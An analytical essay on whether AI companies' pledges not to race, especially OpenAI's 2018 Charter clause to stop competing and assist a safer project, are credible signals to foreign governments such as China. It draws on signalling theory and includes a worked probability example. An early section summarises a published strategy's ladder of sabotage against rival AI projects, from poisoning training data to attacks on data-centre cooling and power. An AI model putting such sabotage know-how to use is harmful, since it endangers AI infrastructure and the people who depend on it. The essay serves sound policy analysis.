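# AI companies' pledges against racing as signals to foreign governments

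## What a company's promise can tell a foreign government

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made anti-racing pledges. These are public promises that, under some conditions, they will stop, slow down, step aside for another developer or cooperate with it instead of competing to be first. In a well-known example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In other pledges, a company offers to slow down or stop if named rivals verifiably do the same.

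The promises come from frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies usually address the public, their own employees and regulators at home, though some appeals go to the US government. In August 2026 Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the field, quoted the core sentence of a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The sentence asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, but it binds no company to anything. Pacing, as people used the word in 2026, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

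China's government mostly overhears these exchanges. It has a large stake all the same in whether the promises are true.

### Why a rival state would care

One reason comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which considers what a state would do if it learned that a rival was close to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.) The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger every state's survival, or it might keep control and develop weapons that nobody else could match, which would leave other states at its mercy. Since no state could accept either outcome, Hendrycks and his coauthors expect states to sabotage such a project before it finishes, and they expect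 this threat to deter open bids for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data or a hacker making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then missile strikes, which the authors think are probably unnecessary. A state escalates because of what it believes about a project, even if that belief is wrong. They write that a project can expect an attack "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

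A foreign government can misjudge a company's promise in two ways. It can sabotage a company that was about to stop anyway and start a needless conflict, or it can trust the promise, hold back, and discover that the company has finished the system it had promised not to finish.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not think promises can prevent either mistake. They dismiss voluntary moratoriums because militaries want exactly the hazardous capabilities that would trigger the halt, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They would rather states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

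The sabotage scenario has precedents in nuclear programmes: the Stuxnet worm, which aimed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's bomb project. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. They note that writers on the subject differ dramatically over how likely preventive conflict is, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They also mention the danger that a government that fears a rival's lead may develop its own AI more recklessly to keep pace. That could happen without any attack on a data centre, if officials simply concluded that the rival's talk of slowing down was a trick.

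However, a foreign government that fully believed an American company would stop might see a chance to overtake it. This gives companies a reason to attach conditions to their promises.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Since the early Cold War, political scientists have studied how to judge an adversary's reassurances, which sound the same whether they are true or false. Game theorists call a promise cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. If honest and dishonest speakers would be equally willing to make the promise, the listener learns nothing from it.

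Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought game theory to nuclear strategy, saw self-limitation as the remedy. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) summarizes his idea that states make a commitment more credible by ensuring that they can't break it or would suffer too much if they did. Schelling saw a paradox in this, because the ability to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

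Robert Jervis considered the same question from the listener's side. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are evidence that is hard to fake because it takes too much to produce or is too closely tied to what the actor is. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* traces the distinction to Schelling's work on threats and sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves.

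A foreign government can check an AI company's promise to slow down against the data centres it is building, which are harder to fake than a press release. Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on computing power, and that satellite images easily reveal undeclared data centres. But the same data centre can train a new model or serve chatbots to the public, so it is better evidence of what a company could do than of what it plans. Hendrycks and colleagues also remark that spying on most AI companies takes no more than an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. If they are right, a competent intelligence service may be able to read what executives tell each other about the pledge, which is much better evidence than the pledge itself and much harder for the company to stage.

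The standard vocabulary for costly signals comes from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), which distinguishes two ways a leader can make a message costly. Sinking costs means taking an action that is costly at the time, whatever happens later, and the textbook example is mobilising troops. Tying hands means arranging to incur a cost later only if the leader breaks their word, typically because an audience at home would punish them for it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. The underlying idea came from economics, where Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a good seller can stand out by doing something that would be more costly for a bad seller.

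*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them, which adds two types to Fearon's sunk and tied-hands costs. Installment costs fall due in the future regardless of what the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the sender recovers something by keeping its word. Quek tested all four types in controlled experiments. Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs added no more credibility than a costless statement did, while high ones added a lot. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. Participants in an experiment are very different from a foreign ministry with its own intelligence service, but the result is discouraging for companies, because a pledge with a mildly embarrassing penalty may be worth no more than a pledge with none.

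Much of this theory grew out of the study of threats. A promise not to race is a reassurance, and whether it works depends on a different comparison of what the sender stands to lose. Andrew Kydd, the political scientist who did most to develop the theory of reassurance, looked for gestures that a well-meaning state would be willing to make and an aggressive one would not. Giving up offensive weapons, for example, is a rather small sacrifice for a state with no plans to attack but a large one for a state that is planning to. This difference makes the gesture informative, and even a large sacrifice proves nothing about a state's intentions if both kinds of state would make it.

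Patell and Guest doubt that sunk costs can distinguish peaceful states from aggressive ones when powerful AI is at stake. A peaceful state on course for an overwhelming advantage might spend a large sum to show that it is peaceful. But an aggressive state in the same position gains more from calming its adversaries, because calm lets it reach the point where it can dominate them, so it will match whatever the peaceful state would spend. Patell and Guest are writing about what governments might do with AI once they have it, whereas a company's pledge concerns building it, but their reasoning also applies to what a company spends to make its pledge credible. A company that expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars will make an expensive gesture if that keeps regulators and foreign governments quiet until it gets there.

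It applies less well to a promise to stop. A company that shuts down its training runs keeps its promise for as long as they stay off, whatever its motives, but it is hard to prove that they are off. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary checking on American AI would have to believe that the systems it knows about are as described and that there are no others, both of which are hard to verify. A foreign government checking on a pause faces the same two problems with training runs.

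Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argued that costless statements by adversaries, known as cheap talk, can change perceptions of intentions. In his model, a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. It can also arm, find new allies or strike first. A hostile statement may provoke one of these responses, so a state has reason not to make it lightly, and other states have reason to take it seriously. This mechanism adds more credibility to threats than to reassurances, because fear of provoking others will not stop an insincere company from making a friendly statement.

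An older result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* treats as the foundation of this line of work, is more promising for companies. When a speaker gives up nothing by sending a message, the message can be more precise the more closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. American companies and the Chinese government would both lose if an AI system escaped human control, but they compete over who leads. By Crawford and Sobel's logic, the Chinese government should give more credence to a company's warning that its own model is dangerous than to its assurance that it would not mind coming second.

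### *Decoding Intentions* and the AI companies

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its case studies cover military AI, American government statements about "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. The brief adopts Quek's four mechanisms and gives AI examples for each.

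| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only on breaking the promise | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens later | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
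| Reducible costs | At once, with some of it recoverable through later conduct | More interpretable models, work on standards |

The brief defines a costly signal as one that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. Strictly, that definition covers tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender loses whether or not it backs down. An anti-racing pledge would fall under tied hands in the brief's list, because it is a public commitment and breaking it would mostly damage the company's reputation. Whether the pledge counts as a costly signal therefore depends on how much the company would suffer for breaking it.

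The chapter on companies uses two examples from 2023. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the tests it had run. Researchers interested in those risks received it well, but it was less effective as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The chapter attributes this to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier as a low-key "research preview". The chatbot's success created a sense of urgency at the large technology companies, and Google set up a "green lane" to release products more quickly. Observers drew their conclusions from ChatGPT, as Jervis would have expected, even though OpenAI had intended only the system card as a message.

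The contrasting case is Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the authors as writing that this delay showed Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to spur. They class the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

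Quek's account gives some reason to qualify that label. Some installment costs are locked in, but others continue only as long as the sender chooses to bear them, so the receiver has to worry that the sender will stop. Anthropic's delay was voluntary, and it ended once a competitor had acted.

A larger difficulty in applying these examples to Beijing is that both concern product releases. Competitors and domestic regulators care about releases, but a rival government worries about what a company builds, since the company or its government can use a model without releasing it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), an essay on how developers can show good intentions, offers two tests of a signal, which are how hard it is to fake and how its meaning changes with the observer. Anthropic's delay does well on the first test, since a company cannot fake a delay to its own product.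 It does badly on the second, because a powerful model that nobody outside the company may use could look like restraint or concealment to a foreign government.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other countries. An official who has never worked in the technology industry may not know whether a company that gives up several months of revenue is making a sacrifice or marketing itself. The summary adds that public and private messages together can be a powerful signal, which implies that a company speaking alone sends a weaker one.

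### Sincerity, durability and the power to deliver

A foreign government that wants to rely on a pledge needs to know whether the company means it, whether the company will still mean it when it has to act on it, and whether the company could carry it out if its government or its competitors refused to cooperate. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion in earlier work between signalling and commitment. Sinking costs is a way of signalling what the sender wants today, while tying hands is a way of committing, because it changes what the sender will find worth doing later. A company's founders may fully intend to keep a promise that their successors will drop under pressure from investors.

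The sincerity of a conditional pledge is especially hard to judge. A company that offers to stop if its rivals do risks nothing while they carry on. If it expects them never to agree, it can make the offer without intending to honour it, and it will look exactly like a company that hopes they accept. The offer becomes evidence of sincerity when the company helps bring the condition about, for instance by paying for inspections that would show whether rivals had stopped.

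Patell and Guest describe two reasons a state's promise may not last, and both apply to companies with little change. The first, which they call type shift, is that the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay, whereas signalling models assume that a sender's character stays fixed. The second, power shift, is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to an actor about to gain enormous power or wealth, so a promise is weakest when someone has to keep it.

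OpenAI has twice given evidence of type shift. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, sat on that board, and Altman had quarrelled with her over the brief's treatment of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, which relays a New Yorker report based on a source familiar with the events, he had tried to turn other directors against her. Pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. A foreign analyst could see that the directors had formal power over the company but had lost a contest with its chief executive in less than a week. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced a pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures from the company, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Toner welcomed the pause as a positive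 sign, but Axios cautioned that nothing assured OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time in future. The pause is better evidence than a statement because it is an act, but the people who argued for it may not be at the company to argue for another.

A company might keep a promise to avoid angering the people it made the promise to. Research on this kind of pressure is mostly about governments, and its findings are mixed. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found that domestic publics seldom punish a leader just for failing to follow through, and that when they do, they tend to have favoured the hard line already. That is a bad sign for promises of restraint. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seemed to benefit, but they cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which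 concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. A company's audiences differ from a government's. Safety-minded employees may resign over a broken pledge and customers may complain, but investors may be delighted.

Patell and Guest observe that an adversary needs a promise to last only until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the adversary has caught up. Repeated contact also lets a sender renew its reassurances as its personnel and aims change. A company that restated its pledge every year, including under each new chief executive, would give a foreign government new evidence each time.

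A company may intend to keep its pledge and still fail, because its government may not let it stop. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a national security directive told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable, which is when the company would have to act on an anti-racing pledge. Foreign governments that know a company is under such pressure also find its promises less credible, even those it intends to keep. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* calls trust in the sector's freedom from government influence critical to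 American technological leadership.

After AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the achievement to American state power, according to work by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. DeepMind's ownership by Google's parent company was enough for them to make the link. The finding concerns military researchers and a company's capabilities, so it does not establish how China's leaders would read a company's promises. But anyone who sees private firms as an extension of the state would assume either that Washington approved a company's pledge, which gives it the state's authority, or that Washington did not approve it and the company will drop it as soon as the government seriously objects.

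Competitors can also undermine a sincere pledge. If one American company stops and the others carry on, a foreign government still faces nearly the same threat.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers, which are not estimates for any real company, show how these doubts combine. Suppose a foreign government initially sees a 0.20 chance that a certain company is sincere, meaning that it would really stop when the time came. This definition includes durability, so a sincere company would still want to stop on the day.

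The company now publishes a pledge. Suppose that 90% of sincere companies would do so, and 60% of insincere ones as well, since pledges please employees and regulators. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability that a company is sincere and makes the pledge by the probability that a company of either kind makes it:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

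The pledge raises the government's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere from 20% to about 27%. A refusal would have changed the estimate more, because most companies make the pledge, whether or not they are sincere. Only 10% of sincere companies would refuse, compared with 40% of insincere ones, so a refusal would have lowered the estimate to about 6%.

Suppose instead that the company does something expensive, which 60% of sincere companies would do and only 10% of insincere ones:

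(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

The act is far better evidence of sincerity than the statement, even though sincere companies perform the act less often than they make the statement. A sincere company is only 1.5 times as likely as an insincere one to make the statement, but six times as likely to perform the act. The objection about sunk costs changes one number in this calculation. If the prize is so large that 40% of insincere companies would also perform the act, the second ratio drops to 1.5 and the estimated probability that the company is sincere falls back to 0.27, the same as after the statement.

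These estimates cover only whether the company would stop if it could. Suppose the chance that its government would allow a stop is 0.30. The chance of an actual stop is then 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, up from 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 before the costly act. The act has tripled the chance, but the foreign government should still put the odds against a stop at more than four to one. Nothing the company does to prove its good faith can raise the chance above 0.30. If Washington became twice as likely to allow a stop, the chance would rise to 0.36 with no further effort by the company.

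Whether 0.18 is enough to change a foreign government's behaviour depends on how close that government already was to acting. Patell and Guest argue that an adversary that is unsure whether AI will bring overwhelming power, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only a little reassurance to refrain from preventive war. A government that had nearly decided on sabotage would need much more than 0.18.

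If other companies must stop too, the figure falls further. With two competitors, each with a 50% chance of stopping, it becomes 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045. This calculation assumes that the competitors' choices are independent of each other and of the government's decision, which is unlikely. If one company stops, the others may be tempted to continue so they can take its customers. But a government willing to let one company stop might order all of them to stop, in which case the foreign government's estimate should depend almost entirely on its view of that government.

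## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter sets out principles for pursuing OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

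Most anti-racing pledges offer a delay, but in its Charter OpenAI offers to stop competing with a safer project that is ahead and to assist it with OpenAI's staff and computers, asking nothing of its other competitors in return. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the forefront of AI capabilities, because the company believes advocacy alone would achieve too little. These commitments are compatible only because OpenAI considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else build safe AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from a coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, quoted this remark back at the company.

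### Who judges the conditions

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the promise applies, so the decision falls to OpenAI. The nonprofit's board would presumably make it, since only the nonprofit can change the Charter, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*. In autumn 2026, nine of that board's 11 members also sat on the board of the company that would have to stop competing, as *OpenAI Report Card* points out. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

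These directors would have to begin with "value-aligned", the vaguest of the conditions. AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what people intend, but the clause applies the word to an organisation and gives no test for whether one qualifies. The best guide is the rest of the Charter, where OpenAI commits to spreading AGI's benefits and avoiding uses that concentrate power unduly. OpenAI's early history suggests a demanding standard. In 2015 Altman wrote in an email that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company, and OpenAI's founders thought that a business answerable to shareholders should not be the one to build AGI. They probably would not have considered Google value-aligned, although it was the competitor most likely to trigger the clause.

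Outsiders can more easily check whether a project is "safety-conscious", because frontier companies publish safety tests and policies. But it is a weak requirement, since a company can be conscious of a danger and still build the system.

To decide whether a rival "comes close", OpenAI's directors would need to know about the rival's unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service with access to the rival's internal messages might know more about those models than the directors do. But it would still have to guess what odds the directors would put on the rival's success, and there is no agreed way to calculate such odds. It also couldn't rely on the two-year trigger, because OpenAI described it only as what a typical condition "might be".

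OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the "case-by-case agreements" also depend on the rival, which would have to accept OpenAI's help. The Charter leaves open whether OpenAI should stop while the two sides negotiate, or what it should do if they fail to agree. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) called on OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would put the clause into practice.

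All this weakens the clause as a way of tying hands, which works only if someone can tell when the sender has broken its word. A foreign government can see from OpenAI's data centres and new models that the company is still competing, but it cannot tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise or has decided that no rival meets the conditions, and OpenAI never has to say which.

### Whether a Chinese project could qualify

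The Charter does not mention any country, so in principle a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou could meet every condition of the clause.

OpenAI's statements to Washington make it very hard to believe that OpenAI would consider a Chinese project value-aligned. In March 2025, it sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and presented the plan as a way for American-led, democratic AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". If Chinese AI is authoritarian because of who builds it, a Chinese project cannot be value-aligned, however careful its engineers are.

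The filing was lobbying, and OpenAI had reason to tell an administration preoccupied with China what it wanted to hear, but the company has made the same case more widely. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, remarked in May 2025 that OpenAI talked "quite a lot" about the importance of AGI arriving in the United States before China. OpenAI's statements that China must not get ahead are much more recent and specific than its general promise from 2018 to help any careful project that does, so they give an analyst in Beijing a better guide to what OpenAI would do.

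Besides nationality, a Chinese laboratory's profit motive could be an obstacle. In May 2025, OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it faced intense competition from businesses "focused on private gain". It named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and warned that AGI might end up in the hands of for-profit companies without a charitable mission. A commercial Chinese laboratory would fail that standard regardless of its ties to the Communist Party. A laboratory run by the Chinese state would avoid the objection about profit but face the one about authoritarianism. The US government, which restricts sales of AI chips to China, is also very unlikely to let an American company hand over its research to a Chinese laboratory.

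The clause is more plausible between two American companies, but using it that way could alarm Beijing. Not For Private Gain argued in its letter that if an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI might do better to assist than to compete, by offering its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. Wiblin suggested adding a commitment along these lines to the Charter. Both were looking for alternatives to a commercial race, and a merged project with a longer lead could spend more time on safety. But that lead would be over China, and the project would combine the computers and researchers of two American competitors. By the logic of Hendrycks and colleagues, this would make it a more urgent target for sabotage than either company was before.

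### The talks with Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI has come close to joining forces with a rival once, in November 2023, during the five days after its board dismissed Altman. That weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. The main account comes from a deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then the company's chief scientist and a board member. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. Toner seemed the most supportive to him, and none of them seemed opposed. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

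The board was looking for a way out of a leadership crisis, not applying the clause, and the talks did not depend on any finding that Anthropic was within two years of AGI. Sutskever's account is one participant's recollection, given about two years later, of a proposal he says he liked less than his colleagues did. Even so, the episode shows that OpenAI directors were once willing to consider combining the company with its closest competitor. For a foreign observer, that is stronger evidence than the Charter because the directors were discussing a real transaction.

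The rest of the week makes the clause less credible. OpenAI attributes Altman's return to a wave of support that included "virtually all of OpenAI's employees". Critics say the employees' financial stakes explain their support, a claim OpenAI calls outrageous and unsupported. Whatever their motives, a board that wanted to assist a rival would need these employees to do the work, and in 2023 they sided with the chief executive against the board. The directors who now control the Charter, except any who kept their seats, owe their positions to the outcome of that dispute.

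### From the Charter to the 2026 principles

OpenAI has changed its stated mission several times since 2016. Its nonprofit must state the mission on its annual US tax return, and the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether the nonprofit should stay tax-exempt. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly as part of a larger community. It dropped the language on community and openness in 2018, the year of the Charter. In 2021 it changed its mission to building general-purpose AI itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022, and in the filing for 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

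The removal of "safely" attracted the most attention. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University and takes the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above safety. OpenAI says it changed the wording but not its goal of benefiting humanity. "Safely" had been in the filings for only two years, although earlier versions did mention safe AI, and the new sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter.

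The 2021 edit matters more for the stop-and-assist clause. An organisation that exists to help the world build safe AI can do so by assisting a rival, but one that exists to build AI itself would give up its purpose by stopping. The 2024 sentence removes this conflict, because AGI could benefit all of humanity no matter who builds it.

The corporate restructuring of 2025 threatened the clause more than any of these edits did. In 2019 OpenAI had created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise capital. The arm's operating agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain, provided that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand the business to a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders.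 The nonprofit would have been left with charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI did not say whether the new company would honour the Charter.

After months of criticism, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let the revised plan go ahead in October with conditions. One condition concerns the Charter, and Not For Private Gain cites a lawyer in the Delaware office who called that condition "one of the key concessions that we got".

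Six months later, on 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the stop-and-assist clause, and Altman does not mention the Charter. In the closest passage, under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is closer to a pause than to stepping aside, since OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards. Altman also promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

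### Abandoned, superseded or still in force

Journalists differed on what the new document meant for the old one. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, treats the clause as abandoned, under a heading that says OpenAI will no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) does not discuss the clause and describes a shift in emphasis from the long-term risks of AGI to current questions about power and prosperity.

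There is a good argument that Altman's principles supersede the clause, because they contain a different remedy for the same problem. In a blog post that April, which Desmarais quotes, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Altman wrote that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The Charter's remedy for a dangerous race was to have one leading project join another, which would leave a single project holding the ring. Altman now wants to prevent that concentration by giving everyone access. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* remarks that Altman's alternative to control by a few companies is access for users, not a range of competing providers. A company that believes it serves humanity by putting its own AI in as many hands as possible has little reason to stop competing and assist another project.

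However, OpenAI left the Charter on its website with the clause intact. A chief executive's essay does not repeal a document that belongs to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had meant to repeal the Charter, Altman's promise of openness would have required him to explain when, how and why.

The timing has encouraged suspicion. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, was suing the company for betraying its charitable origins, and the case went to trial that spring. Deleting the Charter in those weeks would have given Musk an argument, so its presence on the website is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders still believe in it. The trial might also explain why Altman restated OpenAI's ideals when he did. There is no direct evidence for either motive. Willison noticed that another of OpenAI's commitments about AGI seemed to end the day after the principles appeared. Under that contract term, Microsoft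 would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The change may have had nothing to do with the Charter, but it removed one more arrangement under which someone would have lost a lot of money if OpenAI reached AGI.

### What legal force the clause has

OpenAI had a further reason to leave the Charter up, because taking the page down would have broken an agreement with California. Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) goes a little further and lists among OpenAI's commitments that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

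| Document | Treatment of the Charter | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Operating agreement of the for-profit arm, until October 2025 | Puts the mission and the Charter's principles above profit | The nonprofit's board, under the attorneys general's supervision |
| California memorandum, October 2025 | Requires the company to publish it as its principles | California's attorney general, in a San Francisco court |
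| Delaware conditions, October 2025 | Require the company to use its principles | Delaware's attorney general |
| The new company's certificate of incorporation | Includes the mission but not the clause | Nobody, as far as the clause is concerned |
| Altman's principles, April 2026 | Do not mention it | Nobody |

Advocates have drawn different conclusions from these documents. The summary of 80,000 Hours' November 2025 podcast episode *OpenAI* states that the clause "remains binding" and notes that the attorneys general can now sue OpenAI for violating the agreements. Not For Private Gain agrees that OpenAI has recommitted itself to the clause, but thinks it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer interviewed in the episode, also signed the Not For Private Gain statement. The two positions are compatible if the clause binds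 OpenAI only when an attorney general chooses to enforce it.

An attorney general who chose to act would have a difficult case. OpenAI could argue that the California text obliges it only to publish the Charter. It could also change the Charter without the 21 days' notice that the memorandum requires before a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares or a move out of California. It is also unclear whether the memorandum protects the wording of October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI keeps at the same web address. However, disputes go to a court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's written consent. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* adds that the attorneys general made their approval depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions.

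Another provision may support the clause more than paragraph 4 does. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Because the clause appears under long-term safety in the Charter, a director could argue that whether to keep racing is a safety issue and that shareholders' losses are irrelevant. However, the Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but its listed powers do not include lending OpenAI's engineers to a competitor.

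Whitmer saw another advantage to putting the clause in the company's founding documents, because investors could then never claim to be surprised by it. OpenAI did not do this, and a company preparing to go public has an obvious reason not to.

China's government has no way of enforcing any of these agreements. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", which includes the Chinese public. But an official elected by Delaware's voters seems very unlikely to go to court to make an American company give up its lead, especially if China stood to gain.

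### Whether a rival already meets the conditions

Some of OpenAI's critics would say that it should already stop competing and assist another project. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's directors considered it a suitable partner in 2023, which suggests that they thought it value-aligned and safety-conscious enough. By April 2026 it also matched OpenAI in at least one respect, since Desmarais reports that investors valued the two companies about equally, with Anthropic at some $800 billion. As for the two-year trigger, Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term ending in January 2029. If that forecast still stands, then after January 2027 less than two years will remain until the date by which Altman thinks AGI will probably have arrived.

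OpenAI's behavior does not suggest that it is about to assist Anthropic. When the US government cut Anthropic off in February 2026 for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its AI, OpenAI signed a contract with the Department of War to take Anthropic's place.

OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not value-aligned. In April 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition wanted the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether it considered other frontier companies not to be aligned with its mission, and whether it believed humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first. In its letter to California the following month, OpenAI came close to saying yes about xAI, Meta and Google, arguing that they lack a charitable mission. This reply has become weaker since then, because OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation with shareholders, as Anthropic is. OpenAI still differs in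 being controlled by a nonprofit, but most of the nonprofit's directors sit on both boards.

The wording of the clause offers OpenAI a stronger defence. The clause applies only if a rival comes close to AGI "before we do", which excludes a company that is level with OpenAI. Altman's forecast also covered AGI from any source, while the trigger depends on a particular project's chance of success. If there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and four companies are equally likely to get there first, each has only a 20% chance of being first, well below the better-than-even threshold. OpenAI could instead read "success" as building AGI within two years, whether first or not. Several companies could then pass 50% at once, but OpenAI would probably be one of them, so it would still have no rival ahead of it to assist.

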